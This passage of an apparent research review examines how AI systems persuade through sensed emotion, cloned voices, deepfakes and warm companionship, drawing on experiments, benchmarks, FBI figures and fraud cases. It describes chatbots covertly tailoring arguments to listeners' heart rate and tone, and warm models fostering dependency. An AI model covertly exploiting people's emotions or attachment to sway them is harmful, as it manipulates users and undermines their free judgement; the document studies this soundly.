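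After disclosure, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, which could have been chance. The effect on opinions did not clearly change. Disclosure always came halfway through, so Wei and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of having already argued with the chatbot twice. One participant said it was hard to tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals, even when aware of the sensing. The persuasion knowledge model depends on people being able to recognise a tactic, and a general warning about sensors may not enable them to do so.

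The two chatbots differed in their instructions as well as their data, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues had the chatbot reply to 63 remarks from five people, and four researchers judged whether each reply adapted to the speaker's emotion. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both data and instructions, 15.1% when it had only instructions, 2.8% when it had only data and 7.1% when it had neither. The data therefore made a difference once the chatbot had instructions to use them.

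This doesn't show that the data had to be right, because a chatbot instructed to adapt might have responded just as readily to somebody else's heart rate. The main experiment didn't test this, and Wei and colleagues say their results don't establish accurate emotion recognition. They describe heart rate and pupil size as ambiguous indicators. A pulse can quicken from anger, excitement or the effort of speaking, and pupils also respond to light and mental effort.

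The drop in questions may explain the effect more simply. When a chatbot ends its turn with a question instead of a statement, it gives the person more of an opening to defend the opinion they came with. If the drop produced the effect, a developer could get the same result without any sensor by telling the chatbot to ask fewer questions. Wei and colleagues did not test this.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A shift of 0.57 points is 9.5% of the distance between the ends of a 7-point scale, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 18%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an entire typed conversation with GPT-4o moved British adults about as much, yet the shift here is only the extra effect of sensing. Small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

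### How well systems read tone and expression

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), from the voice-AI company Hume AI, tested how well AI models recognise emotion in speech. Models had to choose the main emotion in each of 150 clips from 48 labels, and the best got 22.7% exactly right, against about 2% for guessing. Many of the labels were close in meaning, so some of the errors were near misses. When the models heard two clips and had to pick which expressed a given emotion more strongly, the best was right 88.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

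A persuasive system may only need to detect changes in the listener's voice, which is easier than identifying her emotion. To decide whether to continue with an argument, it could compare how tense she sounds now with how she sounded a minute ago, without determining whether she is afraid or irritated. But models don't reliably make such comparisons on their own during a conversation.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, gave models recordings with identical words in different tones. The models had to choose the reply that suited the tone:

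| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| One remark, choose between two replies | 65.3% | 54% to 100%, median 63% |
| Two versions of the remark, match each to its reply | 91.0% | not tested |
| A longer dialogue, choose between two replies | 54.5% | 87.5% to 93.9%, median 90% |

In the longer dialogues, the user became frustrated at different points, and the right reply depended on which of the assistant's failures had caused the frustration. People found this easy, but the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On single remarks, the best model did about as well as the typical person, but only after the researchers told it to pay attention to emotion and tone. Without that instruction, it scored 55.2%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 3, and newer ones may do better.

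Recognising the emotion also didn't guarantee the right reply. For some single remarks, Gemini 3 Pro could name the emotion and could pick the right reply when the researchers supplied the emotion in writing. Without that written cue, it still chose the wrong reply to 26% of these remarks. This is a failure at the fourth step of the sensing loop, because the system has the information but doesn't use it.

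Live voice systems show a similar weakness. Ayllon and colleagues had fifteen of them respond to the same situations from audio and from a transcript, and people rated the responses. In nine naturalistic situations, four systems did better with audio and ten did worse. In ten scripted situations, ten systems did better with audio and five did worse. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gained slightly from audio in both sets, but nine systems did better with it in one set and worse in the other. These results fit earlier studies described in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), in which audio models relied heavily on words and scored close to chance when only the tone carried the emotion.

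Systems with avatars respond poorly to visible cues. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) showed nine such systems 216 clips of people speaking. Human annotators had noted what each speaker seemed to want but had not said, and which words, sounds and movements suggested it. An automated judge then scored the replies from −3 to 3. A score of 0 meant an ordinary reply that suited the cue when the cue called for no special response, and a negative score meant the reply misread or missed the cue.

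All nine systems scored well for the general quality of their speech and appearance (1.01 to 2.03). But every system had a negative average (−0.35 to −0.02) for responding to the speaker's face, gaze, head movements and gestures. Eight of the nine had positive averages for responding to prosody. Emma, the system with the most human-like visible behaviour, scored below zero on all four kinds of visual cue, so users can't infer from a system's attentive-looking face that it has understood their facial expressions.

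These visual scores are only a little below zero, and nobody has systematically checked the automated judge against human ratings. The judge worked from written descriptions by other models, so it could have missed subtle behaviour in the replies. The scores also don't show whether a low-scoring system never analysed the speaker's face, misread her expression, or read it correctly and replied badly.

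### Whether a face reveals an emotion

Even a perfect record of someone's facial movements might not reveal what she feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough to diagnose an emotion from a face.

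Barrett and colleagues drew on an analysis that combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes, and its correlation with the emotion was 0.31. They also describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight produced the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

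A system has to reason in the opposite direction, from the expression to the emotion, so it needs to know how often people make the same face when they feel something else. Most studies don't report this. In an invented example, a listener is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments. She scowls in 22 of those, and also in 45 of the other 900, mostly because she is concentrating. A system that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about 45 of her 67 scowls and would miss 78 of the 100 angry moments.

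Context changes what a face appears to mean. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a different emotional meaning once the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that when actors posed for detailed scenarios, only their expressions of fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately consistent. Culture also affects how people read a face. Western researchers associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read it as a threat.

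Other psychologists think the link between faces and emotions is stronger than this suggests. In 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who had worked on the analyses that Barrett and colleagues used, concluded from another analysis that there was no meaningful association. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that the same data showed a substantial association, larger than 76% of the combined effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

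Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a strong correlation. A correlation of 0.31 is respectable in social psychology, but it means the expression accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the emotion. A correlation of that size could support a theory about why people smile and still be far too weak for a company to infer how one customer feels.

Witkower and colleagues also object that the main analyses left out studies that compared the same person at different moments. These comparisons matter especially for a system that talks to one person for an hour, because it can learn how she usually looks. A language model can also use what it has just said to her, which is some of the context that a photograph lacks. Research on isolated faces may therefore underestimate what a system can infer in conversation.

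None of the benchmarks compares a system's guess with what the speaker felt, so they don't show how well systems recognize feelings. Ayllon and colleagues used labels from human annotators, and Miller and colleagues mostly used speech they had synthesized to sound angry, sad or surprised. A high score shows that a model agrees with people about how someone sounds, but the speaker may be hiding her feelings from both model and listeners.

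### Persuading on a wrong guess

Poor emotion recognition doesn't fully protect listeners, because guessing their emotions can make a system more persuasive on average even if it is often wrong. Suppose a right guess makes a reply more persuasive by *g*, a wrong guess makes it less persuasive by *l*, and the system guesses right with probability *p*. Guessing helps on average if *p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*). If a right guess gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, the system needs to be right more than 20% of the time. If gains and losses are equal, it needs to be right more than 50% of the time.

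Wrong guesses about a listener's emotions probably do less to weaken a system's influence when it keeps them hidden. If the system says "You sound frightened" to someone who isn't, it will seem foolish and she can correct it, but if its voice merely becomes a little firmer, she has no guess to reject. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, opinions moved away from the chatbot's position equally often with and without sensing. That result gives no sign that wrong guesses put people off, but six conversations of each kind are far too few to rule it out.

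A chatbot can also misread a listener and still give a reply that would have worked anyway. If firm statements persuade most people better than questions do, a chatbot that becomes firmer whenever it detects "anxiety" will persuade more people even if its readings are random, because the readings only trigger the change in style. This is a plausible explanation of Wei and colleagues' results, and an experiment could test it by giving the chatbot another participant's readings.

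A company could even train a system without identifying emotions. Using recordings of thousands of sales calls, the system could learn to predict which reply is most likely to produce a sale after a given change in the caller's voice, without identifying whether the change came from fear, impatience or a sore throat. GPT-4 Turbo did not work this way in the experiment, because it followed a prompt and did not learn from earlier participants. The approach would fail if the company chose a poor measure of success, such as a lower heart rate, which the system might learn to achieve just by boring people.

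A system that misreads a listener can lose their goodwill. In one of Pan and colleagues' clips, a speaker who was distressed about quitting his job said "I'm dead", and the avatar asked whether he was joking. The risk is greater when the system changes what it says rather than only its tone, or when it mistakes a firm refusal for hesitation and keeps pressing.

### Comparison with tailoring in text

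Experiments on personalised text give reason to doubt that information about a listener makes AI much more persuasive. In a 2024 experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers were not reliably more persuasive than its untargeted ones. The later work by Hackenburg and colleagues on conversations also found little benefit from personalisation. Wei and colleagues cite some more favourable results, including messages that worked better when they matched people's personalities or values. GPT-4 also outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, though that comparison doesn't show how much the information helped.

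Unlike a demographic profile, heart rate and tone of voice change during the conversation. A listener's age and politics are weak evidence of whether the last argument worked, but a change in her voice might be better evidence. Live sensing could therefore succeed where profiles have mostly failed. Fitting advice to the user's situation backfired in *Personalized to Persuade*, but that adaptation was in the wording of the advice.

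The comparison chatbot may matter more than the type of data. The large text studies compared tailored messages with strong generic ones, which left little room for improvement. Wei and colleagues' chatbot without sensing could write only two sentences at a time and asked a question in almost every reply, so it was probably easy to improve on. A chatbot with good general instructions and no sensors might have done as well as the one that monitored people's hearts and eyes.

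## Copied voices and faces of real people

Most of the experiments so far used voices and faces the listener didn't know. A voice clone or deepfake of someone familiar also draws on what the listener already believes about that person, which tone and expression can't supply. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call in what sounded like an acquaintance's voice. The caller said a relative was in hospital and urgently needed money. The man sent 95,990 rupees (roughly $1,000) in less than an hour, then contacted the real acquaintance, who had never called.

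### Identity as a persuasive cue

People often recognise a familiar voice within a few words, before the speaker has argued for anything. They then use what they know about that person to judge how honest the caller usually is, whether the caller has any right to ask for something, and how much they would regret refusing. A request in a daughter's voice feels urgent even when spoken calmly, and a payment order in a chief executive's voice sounds authorised.

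In the savings example, a worried tone gives the listener only a weak reason to move her money, but hearing the same ten words in the voice of her sister, who works at the bank, gives her a strong one. Trusting a sister who knows about banks is good reasoning, and it fails here only because the sister isn't speaking. Copying her voice is deception, as defined earlier, because it causes a false belief about who is speaking. The rest of the call may contain no pressure or bad arguments, so a transcript could look reasonable.

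According to the persuasion knowledge model, people watch for tactics from those they think are trying to influence them. They rarely see a friend or a parent that way, so they are unlikely to resist manipulation that uses a copy of that person's voice or face.

Researchers would probably not get ethics approval to phone people using copies of their children's voices and ask for money, so the evidence comes from tests of whether people accept a copy as genuine, experiments with fictional characters, and real frauds.

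### How well people detect cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and ran two tests. In the first, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. In the second, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated.

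| What listeners heard | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | Same person? | "Same" in 100% of trials (median listener) |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | Same person? | "Same" in 83% of trials (median listener) |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | Same person? | "Same" in 11% of trials (median listener) |
| One real voice | Real or AI? | 67.4% correct |
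| One cloned voice | Real or AI? | 60.8% correct |

Listeners accepted a clone as the person about 80% of the time. They usually told similar-sounding strangers apart, so they were not just calling every pair the same. In the second test, people who were listening for synthetic speech caught some of it, although guessing would have been right half the time. Someone who answers the phone at work is more like a listener in the first test, because nothing has prompted them to wonder whether the voice is real.

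Even a suspicious listener would struggle to use this ability. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls use a clone, and a listener judges each call as accurately as the people in the second test. She would suspect about 6 of the 10 clones, but also about 323 of the 990 genuine callers. Fewer than one in fifty of her suspicions would be right, and she would probably soon stop acting on them.

In other tests where listeners judge whether a voice is real, accuracy varies widely but is often 60% to 80%, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Native speakers of the language do better, but people with an education in computing don't. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners leaned towards calling clones human.

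Training has had mixed results. The same review mentions a study in which training sessions helped. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgements.

Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This is sensible but may not work for long, because part of the advantage probably came from the "ums" and false starts of real speakers, which newer speech models can imitate. It also doesn't work against recordings, which can't answer questions. TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*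 describes a man in Hong Kong who lost more than $1.2 million to voice notes that imitated his father.

These experiments don't show how well people would detect a clone of someone close to them. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners compared strangers' voices that they had heard seconds apart. A son who has heard his father's voice for decades might notice an odd phrase or rhythm that a stranger would miss. But he might also be frightened, on a poor phone line, and not listening for flaws.

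Adding a face can make a fake easier to spot. In one large study that Barrington and colleagues review, people identified fabricated political speeches with at least 80% accuracy when they had both picture and sound, but did worse with sound alone. The picture gave them more places to find a mistake. Other studies of talking faces found accuracy only slightly above chance, so accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the fake and how well viewers know the speaker.

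### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Detection would matter less if people could disregard a fake once told about it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether they can in three experiments with 673 people. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some first read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake, while others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

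Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The second experiment had the fullest set of comparisons:

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession obscured | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10% |
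| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 | 63% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82% |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 | 66% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the real footage, raising the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, a little under two-thirds smaller. The warning convinced most viewers that the video was fake, yet nearly half of those who read it still judged Carter guilty because of what he appeared to say. In the first experiment, people who had read the warning also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

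The generic warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much, but it didn't make viewers any more likely to think that this video was a deepfake. It seems to have made them warier of video in general, since it also reduced the influence of the real confession. Telling viewers that the real video was a deepfake similarly reduced its influence. A guilty official could therefore benefit from getting a genuine recording labelled as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

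Many viewers who accepted the warning that a video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning said they believed the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Half of the 30 viewers who accepted the warning still relied on her confession.

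This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it sounds. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they coded these answers, so some of the believers may have had doubts, and it is reasonable to give a little weight to a confession that might be genuine. The scenarios were also fictional, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge may have confused people about what counted as evidence. Some participants may have answered like filmgoers who call a character guilty while knowing that the actor has done nothing. Their written explanations gave no sign of this, but the experiments can't rule it out.

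In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the main finding with much larger samples, in two experiments of 1,250 British residents each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was likely false reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but left it well above the level among people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the witness sought publicity and had convictions for fraud. Together, this information and the warning removed only about half of the effect that the video had when it was unflagged and the witness was introduced as a respected doctor.

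Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. The participants knew that somebody had driven away from the crash, and the fake witness supplied the only suspect. If this is right, a warning should work better when it comes with another explanation of what happened.

British participants also found the witness more reliable, and less likely to be a deepfake, when her synthetic voice had an Indian accent. Spearing and colleagues had expected the opposite, because listeners often judge foreign-accented speakers as less credible. They suggest that people notice flaws more easily in an accent they know well. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites related research in which accent differences biased judgements about whether two recordings came from the same person.

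Neither set of experiments included a group that read the confession or accusation as text. The control groups heard no accusation, so the results combine the effect of an accusation with the effect of seeing someone make it. People also often keep relying on written claims after a correction. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger compared deepfake videos of invented scandals about a real politician with the same scandals in text and audio, and found the videos no more convincing. A label on a deepfake, which EU law requires in many cases, is therefore likely to reduce the harm without removing it, much like a correction to a false news story.

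The videos used by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues showed only fictional people, so viewers had no earlier knowledge of them. Knowing a real person well might help viewers reject a confession that was out of character. It could also make them more likely to believe a confession by a politician they already disliked.

### Three cases

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, Democratic voters, estimated in the tens of thousands, received a recorded call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in it. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the calls, and that a magician made the audio for $150. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but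 a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The automated dialling and the misleading claim that Democrats should save their votes for November required no AI. Democrats would have had reason to distrust the same claim on a stranger's leaflet, but in Biden's voice it appeared to come from the candidate they wanted to help. It's unclear from the case how many people followed the advice. Biden wasn't on the ballot and still won easily with write-in votes.

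In the second case, also from early 2024, the British engineering company Arup lost about $25 million through its Hong Kong office. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video conference in which a deepfake of the company's finance chief confirmed the request. This is the best evidence of the three that a copy made a difference, because the message had already failed to convince the employee. But the call also gave the fraudsters more time to explain their story, which might have helped them even without a familiar face.

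In February 2026, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A call followed in the voice of a senior lawyer the chairman knew. According to Il Post, emails that appeared to come from the lawyer's firm then supplied the account details. Banks and authorities later recovered about €53 million, and €36 million is still missing. These rounded figures leave about €6 million unexplained.

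The fraudsters impersonated the chief executive, whose authority mattered most, only in writing. The call in the lawyer's voice made the request seem to have a second, independent source. The message also explained why Intesa couldn't make the transfers itself, and the sum was normal for a deal of this kind. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the chairman would have paid without the call. The claim that software produced the lawyer's voice depends on unnamed sources and an Italian newspaper's reconstruction, and the chairman might remember the call the same way if a talented mimic had made it.

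| Case | What the copied voice or face added | What ordinary deception supplied |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | The apparent authority of the candidate himself | Mass calls and a misleading claim about voting |
| Arup | Visible confirmation from a senior colleague | A message about a secret transaction |
| Fideuram | Apparent confirmation from a trusted lawyer | A false message from the chief executive, a plausible deal and emails with account details |

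People planned all three deceptions and used AI to make the copies. The cases are evidence that copied identities can help a human manipulator, but they don't show that an AI system would impersonate someone on its own initiative.

They also suggest why judging a voice by ear is a poor defence. The Fideuram chairman got confirmation from someone he knew, but the fraudsters had arranged it. Seth recommends hanging up and calling the person back on a number already saved in the phone. This works however good the clone is, because the person being asked for money chooses whom to call.

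### Losses, and the case for worrying more about text

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most detailed official figures, which cover complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
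|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The $893 million in AI-related losses includes scams that used chatbots to write messages or invent profiles, so it does not measure losses from voice clones and deepfakes alone. The FBI's closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these in 2025.

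A sceptic could reasonably conclude that text scams deserve more attention. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost Americans $7.2 billion, and it typically begins with a text message, an advertisement or a contact on social media or a dating app. Even if losses to distress scams were a hundred times the reported figure, they would be only about a seventeenth of reported losses to investment fraud. Sending text to millions of people also costs almost nothing, so a scam can be profitable even if most of them ignore it.

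The official figures probably miss many copied voices. The FBI can count a complaint as AI-related only if it contains some sign of AI, and the bureau acknowledges that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Some people make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a call that a human impostor made. A few large cases can also change estimates of total losses. The €95 million (about $108 million) taken from Fideuram is more than three times the losses in all the AI-related business email complaints that the FBI received in 2025.

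So the sceptic is probably right about total financial losses, at least for now. But total losses don't show how persuasive a copied voice is in each attempt, and money is a poor measure of the harm from a false confession or a fake instruction to voters. Fraudsters can also combine text and voice. At both Arup and Fideuram, they began with a written message and then had a copy of a real person confirm it.

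## Emotional reliance over weeks of voice use

A fraudster who clones a sister's voice exploits trust built over years between the siblings, but people who talk to a voice assistant every evening may come to trust the assistant itself. The listener in the savings example would then be getting advice from an assistant she has talked to for company for two months, and she would already have told it that money worries keep her awake.

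Influence can build up like this only if a warm voice gets people to talk longer and disclose more, those conversations make them attached, and attachment gives the system's later suggestions more weight. Researchers have found little effect from a warm voice. There is better evidence on how attachment grows, though nearly all of it comes from text conversations. Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade matters most for manipulation, but researchers have barely tested it.

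### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the 28-day ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or an engaging voice instructed to be more engaging than usual. They also randomised the topic. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and some could talk about anything. The trial was completed by 981 people, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

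| Outcome | Effect of text, neutral voice or engaging voice | People who used ChatGPT more |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | None detected | Lonelier |
| Socialising with other people | None detected | Less |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | None detected | More |
| Problematic (for example, compulsive) use | None detected | More |

An engaging voice therefore did not make people measurably more dependent than text did. But with about 327 people per format, a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and those who left may have reacted differently. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they would have missed an early jump. People in the voice groups could also type, which would have made the formats harder to compare. The study used Advanced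 Voice Mode, which spoke in turns, and a full-duplex system might have a different effect.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change.

An earlier analysis of the same trial had more favourable results for voice. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report that voice was associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. With longer use, however, people using the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people using text.

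Adjusting for time spent is risky because the format may affect how long people talk. Suppose an engaging voice draws moderately lonely people into half an hour a day, while only the loneliest people type for that long. Among half-hour users, the voice group would then be less lonely than the text group, and voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect. The later result from Fang and colleagues, that the assigned format made no detectable difference, is safer to rely on.

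*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that the trial's daily conversations did shift participants' preferences for emotional support towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. In two shorter experiments, people typed to a human or an AI system for five minutes about an emotional experience. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally asked for a human.

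### Why heavy users' outcomes don't incriminate voice

The heaviest users in the trial did worse in every format. The researchers randomised the format but let people decide how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use could be a cause of their troubles, a result of them, or both. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends, but would have seen fewer friends even without ChatGPT. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't remove this problem, because the break-up came later.

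The link was also modest. Time spent using ChatGPT correlated at −0.22 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. This is weak evidence that an engaging voice lengthens use when people can choose the topic.

Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. They had a language model look for 25 emotional cues, such as seeking support or using pet names, in 398,707 conversations that ordinary ChatGPT users had in late 2024. Most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, but these users had chosen their format. In the trial, which assigned the format, there was no clear evidence that voice users' conversations were more emotional. ChatGPT's own messages contained more emotional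 cues in text than in either voice.

The older cascaded voice mode, which could not pass on a user's tone, had slightly more emotional conversations than Advanced Voice Mode. This is also evidence against the idea that an expressive speech-to-speech model caused the difference, though users may not yet have been used to the newer mode.

Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode over three months. Most users rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. The cues mostly held steady or declined over time, though a minority of users showed more of them. A trial of a thousand ordinary volunteers would contain few people like this, so its averages can hide what happens to them.

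*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Heavy use may well cause this harm, but a predictive association doesn't establish that it does. Researchers could test this by limiting daily use for a randomly chosen group and measuring whether they spend more time with friends.

### Models that seek a relationship

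Warmth had clearer effects in a trial that controlled it more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a text model, Llama-3.1-70B. They found a pattern of internal activity that made its replies friendlier and more personal, and added or subtracted that pattern as the model wrote. The settings ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with simulated emotions and claims of personal experience). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

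Compared with the cold settings, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6 points out of 100 and their sense that the model understood them by 10. Reliance and comfort with disclosure each rose by less than 3 points. Attachment was strongest at the +0.5 setting and weaker at +1. If voices work the same way, a moderately friendly voice would create more attachment than a gushing one and be harder to object to.

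People grew more attached over time, even as warmth became less appealing. They found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, while their sadness about conversations ending increased. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one.

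Over the month, the warm models did not improve emotional or social health. They lifted people's mood after a conversation, but that benefit shrank.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. Discussing emotional matters raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with discussing politics, while warmth raised it by 2.7 points. This fits the finding that preferences shifted towards AI only after personal conversations. A voice might therefore affect reliance mainly by making it easier to bring up personal matters.

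### Comfort for lonely people, and talking toys

Some lonely people seem to benefit from having a voice to talk to, and attachment to one isn't harmful in itself. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), people used either an audio-only voice assistant or one with video. Their average loneliness score fell from 1.85 to 1.65, according to *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, and it fell more with video.

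Both groups in that study had an assistant, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part or from the passage of time. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 people and found no significant reduction in loneliness. The estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a very large benefit to a large harm (−2.57 to 1.23 standard deviations).

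Typed chatbots have had mixed results as well. In experiments described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a brief chat with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial of 296 new university students in which only texting another student helped, and a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. These results could both be true if chatbots relieve loneliness briefly but not lastingly.

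Daily use of a companion doesn't always become a habit. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the study.

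Children might respond more strongly, but the evidence about them consists mainly of interviews, observation and lists of possible harms. *What Parents Can See* (2026) studies online discussions among parents and teenagers using one such list, which includes overtrust, attachment, manipulation and compulsive use. Some middle-school pupils believe that a chatbot is always correct. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) notes that older talking dolls could perform only narrow, set tasks, whereas new AI toys can hold open-ended conversations and may seem both authoritative and emotionally safe to a child. A child who feels that way about a toy has little reason to question its suggestions. Researchers have yet to test whether children follow a toy's suggestions more as they grow attached to it.

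### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

Closeness and openness to advice can grow together without one causing the other. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. With each session, participants felt closer to the model, disclosed more and became more receptive to its advice. They also came to see it as more competent, and may have learned that its advice was decent, which would be a good reason to listen to it. Participants whose model used personal information about them felt no closer to it than the others did, and were initially less receptive to its advice.

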